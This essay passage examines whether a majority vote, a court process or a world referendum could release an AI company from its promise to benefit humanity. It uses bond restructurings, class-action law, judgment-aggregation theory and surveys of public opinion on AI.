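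American law gives each bondholder strong protection. Under section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act, published by GovInfo, a bondholder's right to payment on the due date "shall not be impaired or affected without the consent of such holder", so no majority can cancel the debt. According to LegalFix's *Directions and waivers by bondholders*, the Act does let holders of 75 per cent of the debt postpone everyone's interest payments for up to three years, if the *indenture*, the original contract that sets the bond's terms, allows it.

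The protection is narrower than it sounds. Education Management Corporation, which ran for-profit colleges, had $1.5 billion of debt, including about $217 million in unsecured notes, according to *Court OKs End Run Around Trust* (2017). Its restructuring plan left the notes' terms unchanged. Mondaq's *Keeping Marblegate in Perspective* explains that noteholders who agreed would receive shares, while those who refused would lose the parent company's guarantee and keep a claim against a subsidiary left as an empty shell. Marblegate, an investment firm, refused and sued.

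The trial court ordered the company to continue guaranteeing Marblegate's notes and to pay them in full. On appeal, the Second Circuit (2017) disagreed, with one judge dissenting, and held that section 316(b) forbids only changes to an indenture's core payment terms without the holder's consent. *Second Circuit Reverses Marblegate Decision Regarding Trust Indenture Act* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) lists these terms as the principal and interest owed and the maturity date. Marblegate kept all its rights under its notes, but nobody was left with the money to pay.

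This would be a poor guide to what promisors owe morally, though it may be correct as a reading of one statute. If the reservoir firm transferred the dam to a penniless subsidiary and told the 40 that their claims were untouched, it would have broken its promise to them. An AI company would also have broken its promise if it moved its technology to a new firm and left the old one with only the mission statement.

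Other creditors do have to accept a majority's decision. In American bankruptcy, a class of creditors accepts a plan if those who vote for it hold at least two thirds of the debt voted and make up more than half of the creditors voting. A judge must then check, among other things, that each creditor who objected will get at least as much as they would if the company closed and sold everything. The 60 villagers, each owed the same $10 a year, would fall short of two thirds, but they would reach it exactly if ten of their opponents didn't vote.

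### Seventy-five per cent, and what a majority may do with it

Governments can't go to a bankruptcy court, so their bonds often contain a *collective action clause*, which lets a large majority of bondholders change the payment terms for everyone. Under the International Capital Market Association's 2014 model clause, holders of 75 per cent of the debt can bind the rest in a single vote across several series of bonds, if the government offers all of them the same terms. Bonds that the government controls don't count in the vote.

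An investor who buys such a bond knows that others may outvote her, and can pay less for it or buy something else. Her purchase is close to the first agreement that Locke and Rousseau wanted. It also answers Simmons's objection, since the investor has agreed to a particular rule for a particular promise and could easily have refused.

But agreeing to a voting rule doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the majority does with it. In *Assénagon Asset Management v Irish Bank Resolution Corporation* (2012), an English court considered an offer by Anglo Irish Bank, which the Irish state had rescued, to exchange its notes for new ones worth 20 cents for each euro of the old. Anyone who accepted had to vote for a resolution that let the bank buy out the remaining notes for one cent per €1,000. Holders of about 92 per cent of the notes accepted. Assénagon, an investment company with notes of €17 million,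 refused and received €170.

Mr Justice Briggs held the resolution unlawful. A majority must use its power in good faith for the benefit of the noteholders as a class, and this majority had helped the bank threaten each noteholder with losing nearly everything. The bank had also become, in effect, the owner of the notes whose holders voted yes, although the terms didn't allow it to vote its own notes.

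Paying people for their votes isn't always wrong. In 2013 the English Court of Appeal allowed a company to pay noteholders who voted to postpone interest, because it had offered the payment openly to everyone. The fault in *Assénagon* was using the majority to punish those who refused. The reservoir firm could offer all 100 villagers $200 to agree to end its payments early, but it shouldn't ask the 60 who accept the offer to vote away the safety of the 40 who don't.

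### Greece changes its own promises

Most of the bonds that Greece owed to private lenders in early 2012 had no collective action clause. But Greek law governed them, so in February the Greek parliament added one by statute. If holders of at least half of the debt took part, the holders of two thirds of the debt voted could bind everyone. Holders of one third of the total (½ × ⅔) could therefore have decided for the rest, but holders of about 86 per cent of the Greek-law bonds agreed. Those who had refused also had to exchange their bonds, and lost 53.5 per cent of the face value.

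More than 6,000 individual bondholders took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found no violation of their right to property in *Mamatas and Others v. Greece* (2016). The Court accepted that Greece had interfered with their possessions, but held that preventing an economic collapse was in the public interest and that the loss was proportionate. If Greece had defaulted, their bonds might have been worth even less. The Court also noted that the bondholders could have sold their bonds before the exchange, and that clauses of this kind were common elsewhere.

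The Court considered whether Greece was justified in imposing the loss, and it didn't need to find that the dissenting creditors had released Greece from its debts. Morally, this looks more like a justified breach than a release. The other creditors' votes mattered as evidence that the loss was justified, because people with money at stake would hardly have accepted such a large loss without a good reason. The votes were weaker evidence than they seem, since many of those creditors were banks that depended on European governments.

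Greece was also the debtor, wrote the new rule and benefited most from using it. A private borrower couldn't have cancelled his debts by announcing that a two-thirds vote of his creditors was now enough. An AI company can't legislate either, but it might persuade a government to do so on its behalf, especially one that wanted the company's tax revenue. The Greek case suggests requiring an emergency that outsiders can confirm and a court that the promisor doesn't control.

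### Class actions and people who never reply

Courts can also end people's claims without a vote. In a *class action*, one or a few people sue on behalf of many others with similar claims, and a judgment or settlement can bind all of them. In US federal courts the representatives must be able to protect the whole class fairly, and a judge must find any settlement fair, reasonable and adequate.

When a class sues for money, its members normally receive notice and can opt out. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), Phillips had delayed royalty payments on natural gas to about 33,000 people, who wanted interest averaging around $100 each. Their lawyers wrote to them all. About 3,400 people opted out, another 1,500 were left out because their letters never arrived, and the remaining 28,100 stayed in the class, mostly by doing nothing. The US Supreme Court held that the judgment could bind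 those who didn't reply if they had received notice, a chance to take part or leave, and adequate representation throughout.

Class actions treat silence very differently from ordinary promising, where a promisor who asks to be released has to wait for a yes. This is justified partly because hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $100, so the class action gives most members something they would not have obtained alone. Silent members also have someone who shares their interests arguing for them before a judge. Neither justification would apply to an AI company that emailed everyone in the world and counted every unanswered message as a release.

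The requirement of adequate representation is a serious problem for a majority that wants to release a promise. In *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), white property owners in Chicago had agreed to keep Black people out of their neighbourhood. The agreement was to take effect only if the owners of 95 per cent of the street frontage signed. The parties to an earlier lawsuit had told the court that enough owners had signed, although the true figure was about 54 per cent. When a Black family, the Hansberrys, bought a house there, neighbours argued that the earlier judgment bound everyone. The Supreme Court disagreed, because owners who wanted to enforce the agreement couldn't represent owners who wanted to resist it.

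By the same reasoning, the 60 villagers can't represent the 40 on whether to release the firm, because that is the one question that divides them. The 40 need their own representative on that question, though the 60 could represent them in a suit to make the firm repair the dam, which all 100 might want.

Some class actions don't let anyone opt out. A court that orders a city to desegregate its schools, for example, can't exempt a single pupil from the effects. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court said that these mandatory classes are for indivisible remedies. It refused to let about 1.5 million women use one to bring individual claims for back pay, since each woman's pay was a separate question. The dam resembles the desegregated schools, but the $10 payments resemble the back pay, so a villager should be able to opt out of a settlement that ends the payments.

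The villagers can only have one outcome for the dam, but that doesn't settle which one it should be or show that a majority should decide. Keeping the dam is also an outcome for everyone, and it's the one the firm promised.

People who don't yet know what they stand to lose need particular protection. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected an asbestos settlement that combined people who were already ill with people who had been exposed and might fall ill later. The sick wanted generous payments soon, while the others needed a fund that would still have money decades later. The Court also doubted that notice of the settlement could mean much to people who didn't know they had been exposed. Many people with a stake in an AI company's promise are in a similar position to the second group, and some are small children who couldn't read a notice.

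### What an AI company could point to

The clearest way to bind a minority is to put the decision rule in the promise. If the firm had promised to maintain the dam "unless two thirds of the residents agree otherwise", each villager would have received a claim that 67 votes could end. Outvoted villagers would have lost only what the firm had told them a vote could take away. OpenAI's Charter contains no such rule, and neither do the broad mission statements of the other AI companies. OpenAI's 2026 principles allow the company, but not the public, to update its positions.

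Promisees could also agree among themselves to let a majority decide for all of them. Humanity hasn't done so, and a company would struggle to arrange it. The company could add a clause to its terms of service under which users accept the result of a future vote, but a user who clicked "agree" in order to draft a letter might reasonably deny that she had agreed to let a vote decide whether she stays protected from catastrophe. Even if every user understood the clause, it would bind only users, and people who had never opened an account would keep any claim they had before.

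The remaining option is a public authority, which can impose a change on people who never agreed to it. The bond cases and class actions suggest that it would owe those people equal terms, an independent judge, separate representation for objectors, and some minimum that no vote can take away. It should also ignore votes that the promisor controls. A national government could provide all of this for its own people, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware already supervise part of what OpenAI does, but none of them has authority over all of humanity.

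A company writing a new promise could avoid much of this difficulty by stating which duties a vote can end. It might say that two thirds of its users can end its duty to provide a free product, but that no vote can end its duty to avoid catastrophic risks. Readers would then know how secure each part was before they relied on it.

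## What a world referendum could and could not do

No AI company has put a voting rule in its promise, but a company could ask the world to vote on whether to release it from that promise. Even if an honest, well-funded organisation ran the vote without fraud, it would have to make choices that could decide the result. Some of those choices would also determine whose claims the vote could end.

### Who votes, and whether to count people or countries

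Nearly three in ten people alive are under 18. Letting 16-year-olds vote, as Austria does, would help a little, but any sensible age limit would still exclude young children. The organisers could give parents an extra vote for each child, though they couldn't check that parents were using it for the child's sake. Or they could leave children out and announce that the result wouldn't affect what the company owed children. This would work for a share of the profits, which the company could keep setting aside for them. But a company that still had to protect every child from a global catastrophe would in practice have to protect everybody else too, so the adults' vote would change very little.

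Billions of people live in states that don't hold free elections. If the organisers count their votes, a government that controls the press and watches the polling stations could deliver hundreds of millions of votes to whichever side it prefers. Leaving these people out would deny them a say because of how their governments treat them. The least bad answer is probably to hold the vote where people can vote freely and treat everyone else as not having replied, which means they haven't released anyone from the promise.

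The organisers also have to decide whether to count people or countries. Counting people would let China and India, which together have just over a third of the world's population, block a release that needed two thirds of the votes if all their voters refused. If each member of the United Nations had one vote, China and India would have two of the 193 votes, while the 97 least populous members, with less than 5 per cent of the world's people, would have a majority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* rejects both methods of allocating votes in a coalition of countries that builds AGI together, and tentatively recommends giving each country a fixed share of the votes. Members of a coalition can negotiate their shares because each can refuse to join. It is harder to see what would entitle governments to negotiate how much a Bolivian's claim counts relative to a Dane's.

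Turnout matters as well. If half of the world's adults vote and 60 per cent of them say yes, only 30 per cent of adults have agreed. A better rule would require yes votes from two thirds of everyone entitled to vote, so that people who ignore the referendum count as refusing. A minimum turnout isn't a good remedy, because opponents can defeat the proposal by staying at home.

### What goes on the ballot

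The question "Do you release the company from its promise to benefit all of humanity?" is honestly worded but vague. Voters would need to know which duties would end, for how long, and what the company planned to do once free of them.

Surveys of Americans suggest how much the choice of options can matter. When a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 favoured care. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre, that also let people say the pace was about right. A quarter of adults said so, while 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent said too quickly, but 16 per cent were not sure.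 The three polls asked different questions, so they aren't a clean test of wording. Still, a ballot with only "yes" and "no" would make unsure people choose a side or not vote.

A ballot about release could also miss what many voters care about most. The Ash Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, argued that public debate had focused on guardrails for AGI and neglected the more basic question of whether we want to build it. A voter who wants a company to stop building AGI might vote no to keep the company bound, or yes because she has heard the company give its mission as the reason for building AGI. The organisers couldn't tell from her vote what she wanted.

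The company shouldn't write the question, since it has a stake in the answer. A group of citizens chosen by lottery could draft several versions and test whether people understood them. Somebody independent would also have to check what the company told voters about the risks, because the company would hold much of the evidence.

OpenAI has funded useful research on the practical difficulties. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what ten teams learned when they tested ways of involving the public in decisions about AI. Many found that people's opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with limited access to digital technology. A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition software struggled with Tagalog and other local languages.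 A referendum held inside a chatbot app would be cheap, but for these reasons it would probably favour the company.

Two votes several months apart would be better evidence of a settled decision than one. The ballot could also offer a release that expired after five years. In one team's sessions, an average of 85 per cent of participants supported a clause for regular updates to a policy on AI, so most people might not want a permanent release.

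### Two thirds, two thirds and one third

Suppose everyone agrees that they should release the company only if the benefits of doing so are large and the risk is acceptable. The voters fall into three equal groups:

| Share of voters | Are the benefits large? | Is the risk acceptable? | Release the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
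| Result | Two thirds say yes | Two thirds say yes | One third says yes |

The company is released from its promise if the organisers ask about the benefits and the risk and draw the conclusion themselves, but not if they ask directly about release. No voter reasons badly or changes their mind between the two methods.

Lawyers noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If one of three judges doubts the contract and another doubts the breach, two judges accept each point but only one thinks the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma* and give a stranger example. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious,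 the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, although nobody wants to give up the pay rise.

A higher threshold would help if there were only two conditions. If a share *a* of voters accepts the benefits and a share *b* accepts the risk, the share that accepts both is at least *a* + *b* − 1. When *a* and *b* are both two thirds, this minimum is one third, as in the table. If the organisers required 75 per cent on each question, both could pass only if at least half of the voters accepted both. But adding conditions removes this protection. With four conditions, a different quarter of the voters could reject each one, so each would win 75 per cent even though nobody favoured release.

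A cleverer method of counting can't remove the difficulty entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a theorem by Dietrich and List about connected questions like these. They consider rules that meet four requirements:

- The rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.
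- It settles each question by looking only at people's votes on that question.
- It accepts any judgment that everyone shares.

The only rules that meet all four requirements are those that copy one person's opinions and ignore everyone else's, so a referendum has to drop one requirement. Asking only about release drops completeness, because humanity would have no official opinion on the benefits or the risk.

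A referendum on releasing someone from a promise should ask voters directly whether they agree to the release. A voter who thinks the benefits are large but the risk is unacceptable has not agreed to it, and the organisers can't create her consent by combining her answer about the benefits with someone else's answer about the risk.

The company could complain that this allows humanity to be unreasonable, since a majority accepts each condition for release and yet a majority refuses release. On the distributive reading, the complaint fails, because each person has answered consistently and nobody has to defend the combined result. The complaint is stronger on the collective reading because, as List and Pettit point out, a group that has to justify its decisions to others will want its judgments to be consistent. A future world body could vote on each condition and release the company if all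 of them passed. But it would then sometimes release a company against the wishes of two thirds of the people it represented, which is hard to defend when their safety is at stake.

The same trouble can arise when the votes are far apart in time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September must decide whether to cut other spending. A company could similarly get a world vote on the benefits one year and on the risk the next, then announce that people had already agreed to its release.

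### What OpenAI has asked the public to decide

OpenAI has said more than once that the public should make important decisions about AI. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", though they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Bounds and defaults concern how AI systems behave. They didn't propose a vote on whether to build superintelligence, but gave their own reasons for building it, including that stopping it would be difficult and risky.

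In his broader principles of April 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI needs to ensure that "key decisions about AI" come from "democratic processes" and not only from AI companies. Releasing a company from a promise to humanity would surely be a key decision. But he didn't set out a voting procedure or say that OpenAI would obey the result.

OpenAI has consulted groups of about a thousand people. In June 2023, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked and suggested endings for a sentence about making AI safe for the public, and they strongly favoured regulation. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to "consider and respond to" the results, which is much less than agreeing to follow them.

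OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. All had to be able to read English, and roughly a third were in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible replies to each. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

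OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, so the participants influenced a real product, but OpenAI decided how much. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it wrote that public input was less likely to change the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up reported in *CoVal*, tested whether the criteria that participants had used to judge replies would predict other people's preferences. They asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, to rank new replies. Given two replies, people preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI released the data as a research tool and warned that it doesn't perfectly represent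 what all people want from AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) had already used public input more directly, by collecting people's principles on an online platform and training a language model to follow them.

The consultation with the clearest effect took place in Taiwan, on scam advertisements that use AI-generated images of famous people. Tang explains in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* that the organisers sent 200,000 text messages and chose 447 citizens who reflected the population. The citizens met online at 44 virtual tables. More than 85 per cent supported the final proposals, and amendments to the law followed within months. The citizens could recommend changes to the law, but the legislature had the authority to pass them.

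Nothing comparable exists for the whole world. Campaigners behind Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* have spent 2026 trying to bring citizens' deliberation into the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and they published recommendations for the Dialogue's next meeting in July. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggested that partners in many countries could hold local dialogues under a common framework and combine the findings in a global report. That would be a good way to learn what people think, but governments and companies could still ignore the report.

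### Why a poll isn't a release

Some campaigners want public agreement before companies build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. The Institute later counted more than 71,000.

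The Statement leaves the judgment about safety to scientists and also requires the public's agreement. This avoids combining one group's view of the benefits with another group's view of the risk, though members of the public may still disagree with the scientists. Its weakness is that "strong public buy-in" could mean a good poll, a referendum or votes in many parliaments. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies lacked "broad public consent", which sounds more demanding. People can buy in to a neighbour's plans for an extension just by liking them, but if he had promised them never to build one, he would need them to release him from that promise.

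American surveys suggest that companies currently lack strong public support for building superintelligence. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the organisers' own polling 64 per cent agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligence. Common Dreams (2026), in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, reports that a larger majority supported a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

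Polls consistently find that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and hardly anyone wants it to develop faster, though the exact figures vary. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. About three weeks earlier, 71 per cent of all Americans had said so in response to a similar question.

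None of these results releases a company from its promise, and they wouldn't even if the majorities were reversed. The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, which had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, is good evidence of what other Americans think, but those other Americans have done nothing to release the company.

The 2,140 people who answered didn't release anybody either. They gave an opinion about the speed of AI development and had no reason to think their answers would change what a company owed them. They could also change their minds the next day, whereas a person who has released someone from a promise can't restore it by changing their mind.

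Another problem with consultations is that the company decides what to do with the answers, as OpenAI does when it asks 1,000 people about its rulebook. In a release, the promisees decide, and if they refuse, the promisor is still bound by its promise. A company that could set aside the answers it disliked would be deciding for itself whether to be released.

### What a yes vote would do under each reading

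A referendum could avoid these faults by asking everyone the right question and telling them what a yes would mean. If 5.9 billion adults were entitled to vote, 70 per cent of them did, and 75 per cent of those said yes, the yes side would win in a landslide with 3.1 billion votes.

On the distributive reading, the company would no longer owe those 3.1 billion people what it had promised them, if they were informed and voted freely. The other 5.2 billion would keep their claims. The company could stop setting aside money for the yes voters, but its duty to avoid a catastrophe would be as strict as before.

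A secret ballot would make even this partial release hard to use, because the company couldn't tell which people it could stop paying. Publishing how each person voted would solve that problem but let governments and employers punish people for their votes. The organisers could run a separate register where people gave up their own shares, which would be safer if signing were voluntary.

The ballot paper would also have to state what happens to the yes votes if the proposal loses. Someone may be willing to give up her share only if most other people do the same. If the paper doesn't include this condition, the company might argue that her yes vote released it from its promise to her even though the referendum failed.

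On the collective reading, the landslide would not release the company from its one promise. Humanity currently has no rule that makes such a vote its decision, and the organisers can't create one by printing it on the ballot. If people had already created a world body with the authority to call binding referendums, the same votes could end the whole promise, including for those who voted no.

On the joint reading, the company would normally still owe everything to everyone, including the yes voters, because 5.2 billion holders of the shared claim haven't agreed to release the company. If a yes vote could remove a voter's own share, the company would owe less money, but it would still have to keep people safe.

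On the purpose reading, the vote would not change the company's duty, though the company's supervisors could consider the result when deciding how it should pursue the purpose.

### Other uses for a vote

A referendum might be more useful for founding a world body than for releasing a company from its promise. The organisers could ask people whether they want an assembly to act for them and whether they accept its voting rules. People who said yes to both would be agreeing to be outvoted later, as members of a savings club do when they join. Nobody else would have agreed to this, but the assembly could still gain wider acceptance over time.

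*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. It compares the AI race to a hunt in which a party can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. A hunter who fears that the others will leave goes after a hare instead. AI companies and governments might agree to slow down if someone they all trusted could assure them that their rivals were doing the same. An assembly could provide that assurance even if it had no power to release a company from its promises.

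Choosing the members would be difficult even with a fair lottery. An assembly of 1,000 would have one seat for every 8.3 million people. India would get about 175 seats, while Iceland would have roughly a one in twenty chance of getting any. Adding seats for small countries would make the assembly more varied but represent people less equally.

Tang also suggests that an AI company could commit in advance to a code of conduct written by an assembly, if the assembly's procedure met certain standards. This would test the company's respect for the public better than asking to be released from its promise would, because the company would take on duties whose content it didn't control.

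A vote could also help a company show that breaking its promise was justified. The company would no longer be claiming that anyone had consented, so the separate questions about benefits and risk would become useful. Yes votes from people who would bear most of the risk would be stronger evidence than yes votes from people who expected to profit. But voters aren't well placed to estimate the chance that an AI system will escape human control, so we would learn more from their answers about which risks they were willing to take than about how large those risks were.

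An emergency may leave no time for a referendum. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits beforehand on what officials may do, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The same approach could work for a company that says an emergency forced it to break its promise. The company would no longer judge its own case, though it would still owe amends to people it had let down.

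Finally, a well-designed survey could find out what people think the companies have promised. Paley's rule is that a promise must be kept in the sense the promisor thought the promisee understood, so the survey's results could be important evidence. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that most Americans don't believe everyone will truly benefit from AI. They could still think that this benefit was promised, just as you can doubt that a friend will ever repay your £100 and still be sure that he owes it to you.

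If most people said they had always taken "benefit all of humanity" as advertising, the companies would have a better case that they had promised nothing. If most said they had expected a share for themselves, the distributive reading would gain support. The survey would be best done before any company requests a release, while people have less reason to choose their answers for the effect they might have. It should also reach people well beyond the United States and let them answer that they had never heard of the promise.
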